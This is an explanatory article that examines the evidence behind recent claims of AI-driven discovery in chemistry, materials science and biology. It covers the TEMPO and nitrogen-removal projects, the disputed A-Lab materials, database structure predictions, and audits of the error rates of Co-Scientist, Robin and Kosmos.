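The repeats show even less than this range suggests, because the pairs were not a random sample. The chemists picked the first four partly because TEMPO had worked well with them, and the other ten to cover a variety of boronic acids. Those ten included only two different sulfonamides.

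Among the ten later pairs, TEMPO helped with all seven electron-poor boronic acids but only one of the three electron-rich ones. In an electron-poor boronic acid, the rest of the molecule draws electrons away from the part that reacts. The benefit in the large screen was also greatest for electron-poor boronic acids. Chemists therefore have good reason to try TEMPO with electron-poor boronic acids, but much less with electron-rich ones.

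The published procedures still contain inconsistencies. For the ten later pairs, the preprint gives two TEMPO molecules per sulfonamide molecule, but the supporting information gives only one, and the weight it lists, 35.2 milligrams, also corresponds to one. For Selectfluor, one of the oxidants in the comparison, the preprint gives half an equivalent and the tables give a full one. These may be simple writing errors, and they don't undo the result, but a chemist who wanted to repeat the later experiments would first have to ask how much TEMPO to add. According to Byrski, people wrote the manuscript, so they aren't necessarily the AI's mistakes.

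### Reviewers and the three other proposals

Four outside chemists read the preprint before publication, presumably the four whom Rzymkowski and colleagues thank for their comments: Timothy Cernak, Mikołaj Chromiński, Abigail Doyle and Patrick Lam. Doyle's group had produced the earlier data on this reaction, and Lam is one of the chemists it is named after. The four were well placed to judge whether the result was new and plausible, but OpenAI doesn't claim that any of them ran the reaction.

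Lam's involvement particularly helps the novelty claim, because he and his colleagues had tried TEMPO in their original work on the reaction. It only occasionally worked better than oxygen, and they tested few examples of each kind of starting material. Most chemists afterwards relied on air. Rzymkowski and colleagues found just two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a closely related compound to develop a method. They therefore claim the first broad test of TEMPO in this reaction and the first evidence that it helps primary sulfonamides. GPT-5.4 had also found the early work and treated it as a sign that the combination was feasible.

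No independent laboratory had reproduced the result when OpenAI announced it on 17 June. OpenAI called replication the stronger test and listed the range of suitable starting materials and the mechanism among the open questions.

The announcement gives few details about the other three proposals. OpenAI writes that experiments in Maria's laboratory proved two of them and disproved the third, and that the analysis was still going on. Outsiders can't assess what "proved" means without the proposals, the data or the criteria. Three successes out of four is also not a measure of how accurate GPT-5.4's ideas are, because the model's ranking and the chemists' selection had already eliminated thousands of other proposals that never reached the laboratory.

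### Removing a nitrogen atom

The second project began on 2 October, when Molecule.one and Google connected Maria to Gemini 4 Argon, a Google language model. IT之家 and UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* relay TechCrunch's report on it and give less detail than the documents on TEMPO. The researchers asked for a valuable new reagent that would make a new kind of reaction possible, and for a one-pot procedure, in which every step happens in the same container. This avoids isolating the product between steps.

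Within three days, the system produced an idea and a detailed plan for removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule, which would join two common building blocks through a direct carbon-carbon bond. Chemists call such precise changes to a molecule's framework skeletal editing. The structures it produces occur in many drugs, so a cheap and reliable method would be useful.

On 12 October, Maria took half an hour to plan 384 reactions, each with a different pair of starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots began two days later. Maria's software finished analysing the data after another six days. It found some intermediates that looked promising, but the nitrogen was still in place.

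The chemists then tested the products and traced the failure to two incompatible ingredients. Neither the AI system nor the chemists who had reviewed the plan had foreseen the problem.

Running 384 reactions had given little protection against this mistake, because nearly every well contained the same two ingredients and so depended on the same assumption. A trial with a few wells might have revealed the problem before the robots filled the rest. The TEMPO screen was less vulnerable because it varied the oxidant, base and solvent, so one bad ingredient would have spoiled only some of the conditions.

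One of the 384 reactions worked, and it did not contain the incompatible combination. A single success among hundreds of failures could easily be a false positive. The chemists did some of the follow-up experiments themselves, then handed the work back to Gemini and Maria with instructions to replace the problem ingredient and change other conditions. In the next automated round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, six of seven one-pot reactions made the intended change.

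The success rates from the last two rounds are hard to compare. The news accounts don't give the minimum yield that counted as a success, and a trace of product is much less useful than a yield of 50%. The 96 attempts were also part of a search for better conditions, so 39% is not the share of starting materials that would work with the final method. For the one-pot reactions, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 49% to 97%, again assuming a random sample. The team concluded on 1 November that the reaction works with a broad range of starting compounds. That may be right, but seven one-pot runs are limited evidence for it.

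The researchers also found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited. Unlike the incompatible ingredients, this is a problem someone can catch by reading the papers. A wrong citation can make a plan look better supported than it is, or make work that has already been done look new. It's unclear from the news accounts how many citations were wrong or whether any influenced the experiments.

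By 1 November, the project had taken a month, including the failed plate. Analysis of that plate ended around 20 October, so the diagnosis, the repeats by hand and two more rounds of automated reactions took about 12 days. People checked the results quickly in this case, but the team was giving its full attention to one reaction. The companies published the results as a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, according to Псковская Лента Новостей's *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию*.

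The two projects needed somewhat different checks. TEMPO changed the yield of a known reaction, so the comparison with a control mattered most. In the nitrogen project, chemists mainly needed to check whether the product had the intended structure. The table compares the two projects on the six questions that apply to any such result.

| Question | TEMPO, with OpenAI | Nitrogen removal, with Google |
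|---|---|---|
| Was the planned experiment the one performed? | Only partly: chemists removed DMSO, and the starting materials and copper levels also changed | Chemists adjusted the plan, but two ingredients reacted with each other |
| Is the product the substance claimed? | Mass measurements in the screen; nuclear magnetic resonance for four products made by hand | Chemists tested products from the first plate; the news accounts don't name the methods |
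| Is the measured effect real? | Higher average yields in two rounds; 11 of 14 repeats by hand improved | Some experiments by hand; 37 of 96 automated attempts and then 6 of 7 one-pot runs succeeded |
| Is the explanation right? | Open: TEMPO may protect the boronic acid or speed up the coupling | Chemists explained the first failure; the news accounts describe no test of how the final reaction works |
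| Is the result new? | Database search and four outside chemists; earlier, narrower uses of TEMPO exist | The news accounts describe no separate search; the AI misread some cited papers |
| Does another laboratory get it too? | No replication at publication | The news accounts mention no replication |

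## Did a robot laboratory really make new materials?

In the two chemistry projects, people examined products by hand before the companies announced anything. At the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, much of the checking came after publication. The original paper reported that robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The corrected paper, published more than two years later, reports 36 and describes them as new to the laboratory's software, but not necessarily to science.

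The A-Lab makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates by mixing ground ingredients and heating them until they react, a method called solid-state synthesis. The team gave it a list of target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. Software trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make each one. Robots then mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took an eight-minute X-ray measurement. If other software estimated that less than half of the powder was the target, the laboratory tried another recipe. In all, it tested 353 recipes, and 30% produced their target.

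### Seventeen days and two years

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the result in *Nature* on 29 November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, after anonymous referees had reviewed it. Chemists led by Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London soon raised objections, and posted a preprint of their critique in January 2024. Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in the published version, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), that none of the materials was new.

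| Date | Event | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | *Nature* publishes the claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets | 0 |
| 8 January 2024 | The critics post their preprint | 40 |
| 7 March 2024 | The journal *PRX Energy* publishes the critique | 99 |
| 2026 | *Nature* publishes a correction: 36 compounds from 57 targets | At least 764 |

The correction took at least 45 times as long as the robots' run, but the two periods cover different kinds of work. The 17 days exclude building the laboratory, choosing the targets and writing the paper, while the 764 days include more than checking. The main objections were public within six weeks. The rest of the time went on arguing about them, reanalysing the data, reviewing the reanalysis and editing the paper, but nobody has published how long each of these took.

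The correction also changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. But in the PubMed Central archive, a one-line summary above the corrected paper still includes the old claim that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

### How X-rays identify a powder

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction, and the small box that repeats is its unit cell. In powder X-ray diffraction, an instrument shines X-rays of a single wavelength on the powder and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. At most angles, the waves scattered by different layers of atoms cancel out. At a few angles they reinforce each other, and the detector records a peak. Bragg's law gives those angles:

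λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers, and 2θ is the angle between the incoming beam and the detector. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on which atoms are where in the cell.

Nobody can simply read the structure off the pattern, because a powder measurement compresses a three-dimensional arrangement into a single curve and different structures can give the same one. Chemists therefore usually work backwards, with a method called Rietveld refinement. They start from a candidate structure, calculate the pattern it would produce, and adjust details such as the cell size and peak widths until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. If the powder contains several substances, the fit also estimates how much there is of each. A common score for the fit is the weighted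 residual:

*R*wp = √(Σ *w*(*y*measured − *y*calculated)² ÷ Σ *w* *y*measured²)

The sums include every point on the curve, *w* gives more weight to points measured more precisely, and a lower score means a closer fit.

A low score shows that the candidate is compatible with the data, but another candidate may fit just as well. The score also doesn't distinguish important misfits from trivial ones. A slightly wrong shape for a tall peak can raise the score as much as a missing small peak, although the missing peak may prove that the structure is wrong. Leeman and colleagues argue that no score on its own can show that a structure is even approximately right.

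The A-Lab used one program to suggest which substances were in the powder and another to do the refinement. According to the supplement to the corrected paper, the team trained the refinement program to reach a low *R*wp in few steps, using eight patterns from samples of a single compound. They tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, and it estimated the proportions reasonably well. This was narrow preparation for a set of targets that spanned 33 elements. People took over when the automatic fit was poor.

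### Magnesium, nickel and a missing peak

Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel, is a good example of the disagreement. It has the same basic structure as table salt. Its unit cell is a cube with metal atoms at the corners and in the middle of each face, and oxygen atoms in between. In the predicted compound, the corner atoms are nickel and the face atoms are magnesium. Eight cubes share each corner and two share each face, so there are three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom.

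The same atoms can also form a disordered crystal, in which magnesium and nickel occupy the metal positions at random, still in a three-to-one proportion. Chemists call this compositional disorder. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix this way in any proportion, as two liquids might, so the result is called a solid solution.

X-rays can tell these two versions apart. Picture the cube in layers parallel to one face, half a cube edge apart. In the ordered compound, a layer that is half nickel and half magnesium alternates with one whose metal atoms are all magnesium. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition. At one particular angle, waves from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step. If the layers are alike, the waves cancel completely. If the layers differ, a peak remains, with an intensity proportional to

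(*f*Ni − *f*Mg)²

where *f* is how strongly each atom scatters X-rays, which is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. Nickel has 28 and magnesium 12, so the peak should be easy to see. For a cube edge of 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and the usual copper X-rays of 1.541 ångströms, Bragg's law puts it at 21.1°.

Leeman and colleagues found no peak there in the A-Lab's data. They also looked at the cube edge, which shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide as nickel replaces magnesium. A value of 4.203 is about 26% of the way, close to the 25% nickel that Mg₃NiO₄ should have. The powder therefore contained the right metals in the right proportions and in a single crystal structure, but the metals were mixed at random. The corrected supplement cites a 1992 study of this series of solid solutions.

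After the robots failed to make this compound, people reground the powder and heated it again, and the researchers counted the result as a success in addition to the 41. The structure file they supplied with the paper shows the two metals mixed, so the two sides largely agree about what was made but disagree about whether it was the target. The same issue affects one of the 41, Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂. The predicted compound should give a strong peak at 17.9°, which the measured pattern lacks. The researchers' file also shows nickel and antimony mixed, and another group had reported this disordered version in 2003.

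X-ray patterns sometimes can't distinguish a predicted compound from a known one. In the predicted Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, tin and antimony occupy separate positions, while in the known, disordered compound, a relative of the pigment Naples yellow, they share positions. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so the two compounds produce almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern with the known compound and some tin oxide. This doesn't rule out the ordered version, but they argue that a pattern is not evidence for a new substance if known ones can explain it.

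### The case against the A-Lab

The critics went through 43 compounds, the original 41 and two that people had helped to make. The A-Lab had classed 36 of these as full successes, meaning that the target made up more than half of the powder. (This is a coincidence: they are not the 36 compounds in the correction.) Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
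|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Very poor fit, often with strong peaks unexplained | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Somebody had already reported the compound | 3 |

The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉. The evidence that the A-Lab made it is convincing. In 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, mineralogists reported that the compound occurs naturally as the mineral crocobelonite.

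Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three compounds as predicted, although two of the three patterns fit poorly and one of those two came from a product that people had reheated. Others had already reported all three compounds between 2021 and 2023, so by this count the A-Lab made 3 of its 58 targets (5%) and discovered no new materials.

Leeman and colleagues based their critique on published graphs and made no new samples. Their software had trouble reading the green dots that marked the measurements, so they reconstructed the data by adding the plotted fit to the plotted error. They don't claim their fits are definitive. For many compounds, they only listed known substances that might explain the pattern, which is enough to cast doubt on a discovery but not to establish what was in each powder.

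### What the authors still claim

In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that their claims of novelty were open to misinterpretation and that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been included in the software's training data by mistake, so it wasn't new even in that sense. They refitted the X-ray patterns for the remaining 40 by hand. In 36 cases, they could explain the pattern satisfactorily only if they included the target. In the other four, the target and known substances were too similar to tell apart with X-rays. Reviewers assessed this reanalysis after publication.

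The 36 include targets that formed with some disorder. The calculations behind the predictions can't handle a position in the crystal that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, so the databases list ordered structures even for materials that are disordered in reality. The authors therefore count a recipe as a success if the robots make the right composition with the right basic structure.

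That definition is sensible for testing whether a laboratory can make a requested compound. But it doesn't work for discovery, because it allows a solid solution from the 1980s to count as the successful synthesis of a predicted new compound. The difference matters because, as Leeman and colleagues point out, disorder changes the magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties that people look for in new materials.

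"New to the platform" is also a weak form of novelty. The team chose targets that the Materials Project, a large database of calculated structures, marked as "theoretical". It then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Many known compounds still got through, and the supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆ are among the few with no such report, so they have the best claim to be new, but the original evidence for them was weak. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for KBaGdWO₆ and KBaPrWO₆ meaningless. The expected X-ray pattern of CaNi(PO₃)₄ is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so X-rays alone couldn't show that any calcium had entered the crystal.

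Much of the dispute therefore comes down to what each side counts:

| What counts as a success | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The A-Lab reported the target in the powder | 41 of 58 | Original paper |
| A manual fit needs the target, whether ordered or partly disordered | 36 of 57 | Corrected paper |
| The predicted ordered structure formed, even if already known | 3 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |
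| The predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported it before | 0 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |

The amount of target material in each sample also matters. In seven of the original 41 samples, the target made up less than half of the powder, and the authors acknowledge that many of the 36 contain prominent by-products. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that such laboratories report attempted actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims as separate numbers. For the A-Lab, this would at least have separated the 353 recipes from the far smaller number of compounds that other chemists accept.

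Some of the disagreement is about facts rather than definitions. The A-Lab classed Ba₂ZrSnO₆ as a full success. Leeman and colleagues fitted the same pattern as a mixture of two unreacted ingredients, 44% of a known compound without zirconium, and 21% of a known compound in which zirconium and tin share positions. Even if that last compound counts as the target, it makes up well under half of the powder, so at least one of the two analyses must be wrong about what the robots made.

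More X-ray fitting may not settle such cases, but other measurements could. For example, the critics suspect that the chromium in K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ had formed a separate oxide. An electron microscope that maps the elements grain by grain could show whether titanium and chromium are in the same crystals. The A-Lab team used this method on one target it had failed to make and found that much of the phosphorus had evaporated. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the composition of every material claimed as new.

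On the evidence so far, the A-Lab is a fast way to try out recipes, and the team behind it has a reasonable case that it often makes the intended composition. There is no good evidence that it has discovered a new material. Leeman and colleagues add that it may not even save time if the work has to wait for people to analyse the results.

### How often do predicted compounds form?

Part of the trouble came from the predictions, which included ordered versions of materials that are normally disordered. This problem matters beyond Berkeley because researchers need to know which predictions are worth testing. At about the same time as the A-Lab paper, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a set of up to 2.2 million crystals that its models predicted to be stable. Trying to make them all at the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days would take about 1,800 years.

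Chemists usually consider a compound stable if it has less energy than any combination of other substances with the same overall composition. Such a compound should not break down into those substances. It is said to lie on the convex hull, the boundary that the most stable substances form on a graph of energy against composition. The databases calculate this boundary at absolute zero, using only the structures they contain.

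*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, by Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (November 2026), reports tests of 34 such predictions. The University of Florida group chose three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc under argon and kept some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and the compound had not been reported before, which was a stricter standard than the A-Lab's.

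| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| An ordered structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A different ordered structure, slightly above the hull | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something the group could not identify | 4 |

Three compounds, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, met the standard. That is 9% of the attempts, and the 95% Wilson interval would be 3% to 23% if they were a random sample. GdPt₂Ge is only a partial success for the databases, because the group picked it from OQMD but it formed the structure favoured in Alexandria. A fourth compound, YCoSi₃, formed a previously undescribed structure, which was not quite the one predicted, and a 1974 study had listed its composition. Another, YAl₃Cu₂, had a new composition and mostly followed the predicted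 order, but the same elements were known to form that type of structure in other proportions.

Three of the eight ordered products, YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi, were already known. The group had relied mainly on the databases to exclude known compounds and found the earlier papers only in a more thorough search afterwards. YSnCu is even in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard collection of measured structures, yet the Materials Project labels it "theoretical". The A-Lab team had used that label to choose its targets.

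The databases also contradict each other. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one, 14 are stable according to one database and unstable according to another. For two compounds, the calculated energies differ by about 100 millielectronvolts per atom, which is more than the predicted stability margin of any successful target.

Some of the failures may not be final. Heat favours disorder, and a molten sample that cools quickly can keep it, so another method might still produce some of the ordered compounds. X-rays also left two results uncertain. The group classed both products as disordered, with iron and cobalt sharing positions, but either could be the predicted compound. Iron and cobalt differ by a single electron, so the peaks that would reveal their order should have at most 0.04% of the intensity of the strongest peak. To reduce the risk of seeing only what they hoped for, Di Gianluca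 and colleagues fitted ordered and disordered models of every target. Dara, a program that tests several structures against an X-ray pattern, builds on a similar idea.

They also looked for signs that could have separated the good predictions from the bad in advance. One is the probability that a compound is disordered, which a model by other researchers estimates from the composition alone. None of the 14 targets with an estimate above 50% formed as an ordered compound. A second sign is whether calculations of the atoms' vibrations suggest that the structure would hold together. Eleven targets had a disorder estimate below 20%, lay below the hull in OQMD and passed the vibration test. Eight of these formed an ordered compound, and none of the other 23 targets did. The group worked out this combination after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new targets. It also doesn't show whether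 a compound is new, as three of the eight were already known.

### Why another group got 15 out of 16

Gautier's group did far better. Di Gianluca and colleagues write that the group tried to make 16 previously unreported compounds that it had predicted to be stable. It also used arc melting followed by heating, and 15 of the 16 formed in the predicted ordered structure.

That group drew its targets from one chemical family rather than a general database. The family consists of compounds of three elements in equal amounts, with 18 outer electrons per formula unit, and chemists understand well what makes them stable. Of the 483 possible combinations, 400 were unreported. For each set of elements, the group calculated the energies of the known compounds and of hypothetical ones modelled on known relatives, so it compared the target with plausible competitors.

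The targets were also calculated to be stable by wide margins. The six that came out as a single pure substance were at least 130 millielectronvolts per atom more stable than the alternatives, about five times the typical margin among the Florida group's eight ordered products. A moderate error in the calculation wouldn't change whether they are predicted to be stable. Ten of the 15 targets also had a low estimated risk of disorder.

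Fresh calculations aren't enough by themselves. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite another group that also calculated its own hulls, for sulfides and selenides, and made none of its 15 candidates. A third group found new compounds in only one of six predicted oxide systems, and they weren't the ones it had predicted. The success rate of 15 out of 16 is therefore good evidence that predictions can work in a well-understood family with large margins. It shouldn't be applied to the databases as a whole, where many predictions lie close to the hull and outside well-understood families.

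### GNoME and MatterGen

Leeman and colleagues suspect that GNoME's predictions have the same problem with disorder as the A-Lab's targets. They noticed similar cases among the predictions, and the GNoME paper doesn't mention compositional disorder. They had looked at only a small fraction of the entries, though, so this doesn't show how many are affected. They also credit GNoME, which was trained on a 2021 copy of the crystal database, with predicting some compounds that other groups have since made. Those compounds are no longer new, but they are evidence that the predictions can be right.

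In a demonstration of MatterGen, Microsoft's model for generating crystal structures with requested properties, the model proposed TaCr₂O₆, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and researchers made a sample in the laboratory. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) reports that the sample was a disordered form, Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂, which Di Gianluca and colleagues trace back to a synthesis in 1971. Dividing the first formula by three gives the second, so both describe the same elements in the same proportions, but someone who searches a database for the first may not find the second.

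## How often are research agents wrong about ideas, data and novelty?

The A-Lab's software could choose a bad recipe or misread an X-ray pattern. A research agent can go wrong in more ways because it may also decide what to study, read the literature and draw conclusions from it. A bad idea wastes an experiment, a bad analysis can turn a good experiment into a false claim, and a mistaken novelty claim credits the agent with something people already knew. Researchers have tested agents for all of these errors, but usually on only a few cases, and several of the tests come from the developers of the system being tested.

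### How an agent ranks its own ideas

Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, propose hypotheses for scientists to test. *Nature* published papers on both systems on 19 May 2026, and Nature Asia reports that both teams want a scientist to stay involved. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both groups present only biological data, and that the hypotheses are mostly simple ones that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

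A user of Co-Scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Agents built on Google's Gemini models then search the literature and draft hypotheses, while other agents criticise, combine and rewrite them. The hypotheses compete in a tournament in which a language model compares two at a time, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists. The winner gains rating points and the loser drops some, under the Elo system that chess players use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*A and *R*B, the expected chance that A wins is

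1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points means that A should win about 76% of the time.

Google's researchers found that on difficult exam questions, answers with higher ratings were more often correct. This is encouraging, but exam questions have known answers. The rating of a new hypothesis only shows how the model ranked it against the others, and one hypothesis will always rank highest even if all of them are wrong.

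Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe a more fixed procedure. The user enters the name of a disease. Robin reads about it, lists ten mechanisms that might cause it, and finds a laboratory test for each. A language model compares the ten proposals in pairs, and the best one becomes the experimental strategy. Robin then suggests 30 existing drugs, writes a report on each and ranks them in the same way. Checking every pair of 30 drugs would take 435 comparisons, so Robin makes 300 at random, which gives each drug about 20. From the results it estimates a strength *s* for each drug, such that

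chance that drug *i* beats drug *j* = *s*i ÷ (*s*i + *s*j)

This is the Elo formula in another form, with *R* = 400 log₁₀ *s*.

The judge was Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It followed instructions that another model had written based on experts' comparisons of pairs of hypotheses. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice as many as expected by chance. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts only 61%. Random choices would match half the time, so the expert preferences that the judge imitates are quite unstable.

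The ranking is therefore repeatable and similar to experts' preferences, but this doesn't show whether drugs near the top work more often than drugs near the bottom. Finding out would require testing some low-ranked drugs as well, and the Robin team began with the top five.

### What worked in cells

People chose five of the drugs that Co-Scientist had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. If the five were a random sample of its suggestions, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 23% to 88%. But because people picked them, the result reflects the selectors' judgement as well as Co-Scientist's suggestions. Many compounds also harm cancer cells in a dish, so without a comparison group of drugs that Co-Scientist didn't suggest, we can't tell how much better three out of five is than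 guessing.

The experiment on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, did compare Co-Scientist's picks with a human expert's. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked in laboratory-grown liver tissue, and neither of the expert's two did. But if two of the five drugs work and it makes no difference who picked them, three of the ten possible pairs of working drugs come entirely from Co-Scientist's list. Luck alone would therefore produce this result 30% of the time, even though it is the best Co-Scientist could do with two successes.

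Robin's example was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells swallows their worn-out parts, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more. Ghareeb and colleagues tested five treatments, gave Robin the data, then tested ten more drugs from its next list. One of the first five, Y-27632, increased swallowing, as Robin had predicted from earlier preclinical work. In the second round, ripasudil, a related drug that doctors in Japan use for glaucoma, increased it more.

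Finch, the part of Robin that analyses experiments, reported that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human analysis of the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues give the human figure in parentheses and don't explain the difference. They write that the human analysis also subtracted background light, but that there was very little of it. Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, gives a 1.89-fold increase for the *Nature* version of the paper, which is close to the human figure.

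Ripasudil had an effect in both analyses, so someone checking only Finch's conclusion would mark it correct. A scientist choosing a dose or comparing ripasudil with another drug would also need the size of the effect. Finch can also give different answers when it analyses the same data twice, so Robin has it run up to ten analyses and looks for a consensus. This helps with random variation but not with a mistake that all ten make.

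The test was a simplified model of the eye. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the researchers used glowing beads they had on hand. The cells came from a standard laboratory line, and the experiment ended about four hours after the researchers added the drug. It can't show whether enough ripasudil reaches the back of a patient's eye, whether it is safe there for years, or whether it slows the loss of sight. The same limits apply to the leukaemia and liver results. For instance, a drug that kills leukaemia cells may kill healthy blood cells at the same dose.

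Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026) say in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the *Nature* paper adds tests in primary human retinal cells, which are taken from human tissue rather than from a long-established cell line. These tests make the result more convincing, but it is still a result in cells, and ripasudil would have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials before doctors could use it for this disease.

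### Is Robin really 200 times faster?

FutureHouse claims that Robin works 200 times faster than people, based on an estimate of how long the same intellectual work would take by hand. Clinical Laboratory International gives 872 to 937 hours for a person and less than two hours for Robin, which would make Robin more than 400 times faster. The claim of 200 is cautious by that measure. The human figure is less reliable than Robin's because nobody timed a person doing the work.

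Most of the estimate seems to be reading time. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that Robin went through 551 papers in about half an hour, which would take a person an estimated 540 hours, or nearly an hour per paper. Several of the researchers behind Robin later assumed 15 minutes per paper when they estimated the time saved by a newer system, Kosmos. At that speed, the 551 papers would take 138 hours. If the total estimate includes the 540 hours, this change reduces it to between 470 and 535 hours.

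An expert also wouldn't read all 551 papers, because she would already know some of them and skip many others after reading the abstract. A fairer comparison would ask a group of specialists to find drugs for the same disease and measure how long they took to produce a list that did as well in the laboratory.

The estimate also leaves out the time people spent running the experiments. Before each swallowing test, the cells had to grow until they covered the bottom of the well and then sit for another seven days. The project included three such experiments, one of them to study gene activity. If they ran one after another, they took at least three weeks. At 40 hours a week, 900 hours of reading and analysis would take a person 22.5 weeks, or 25.5 weeks with the experiments. With Robin, everything would take just over three weeks, which is roughly eight times faster, or about five times faster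 using the shorter reading time. Either would still save a laboratory a lot of time, but far less than a 200-fold speedup would.

### An audit of 102 statements

The most detailed count of an agent's errors is of those made by Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. For up to 12 hours, its agents analyse the data, search the literature and add their findings to a shared store of information, which Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 166 data analyses and 1,500 papers, and produces three or four reports. Every statement in a report cites either a paper or the code behind the analysis.

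Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They called a statement supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and refuted if they got a different result. The percentages for the three kinds of statement correspond to these numbers:

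| Kind of statement | Supported | Refuted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 8 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 5 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 | 8 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 21 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements, which interpret the data in light of the literature, made up 19% of the sample but 38% of the errors. The sample included only 19 of them, so the Wilson interval for their accuracy is wide (36% to 77%), and Kosmos's true accuracy on synthesis may be much higher or lower than the measured 58%. The sample also came from three reports chosen as "representative", and other reports could have given different percentages.

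One of the runs shows how a synthesis can go too far. Kosmos received measurements of substances in the brains of mice, and some of the mice had cooled down in a way that protects the brain from injury. It concluded that the chemistry of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had changed most. The researchers who collected the data had found the same in work they hadn't yet published, and Kosmos's estimates for the 15 substances that changed most were almost identical to theirs. That agreement suggests that the code worked, but it doesn't independently confirm the finding, because both analyses used the same data.

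Kosmos then attributed the extra nucleotides to the brain recycling old material rather than making new nucleotides from scratch. But the dataset only contained the amount of each substance at one moment, and measurements over time are needed to show how fast a cell makes something. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive.

Readers usually rely most on synthesis statements, because these explain what the results mean. But synthesis statements depend on other statements that may be wrong. If an argument needs five statements to be true, and each has an independent 79.4% chance of being supported, all five hold only 32% of the time. Errors in a real report aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Still, a report whose individual statements are mostly accurate can reach a wrong conclusion.

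The audit also can't detect some false findings. Suppose a dataset contains no real effects, and each of Kosmos's 166 analyses runs one statistical test at the usual 5% threshold. About eight tests will look significant by chance. A scientist who repeats one of those eight on the same data will get the same significant result and may mark the statement as supported. Finding the error requires new data, or at least a record of how many tests the agent ran before reporting the result.

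### Two papers rejected by the people who knew the answer

In mid-2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could answer a whole research question (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). They took the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same problems, graded the results.

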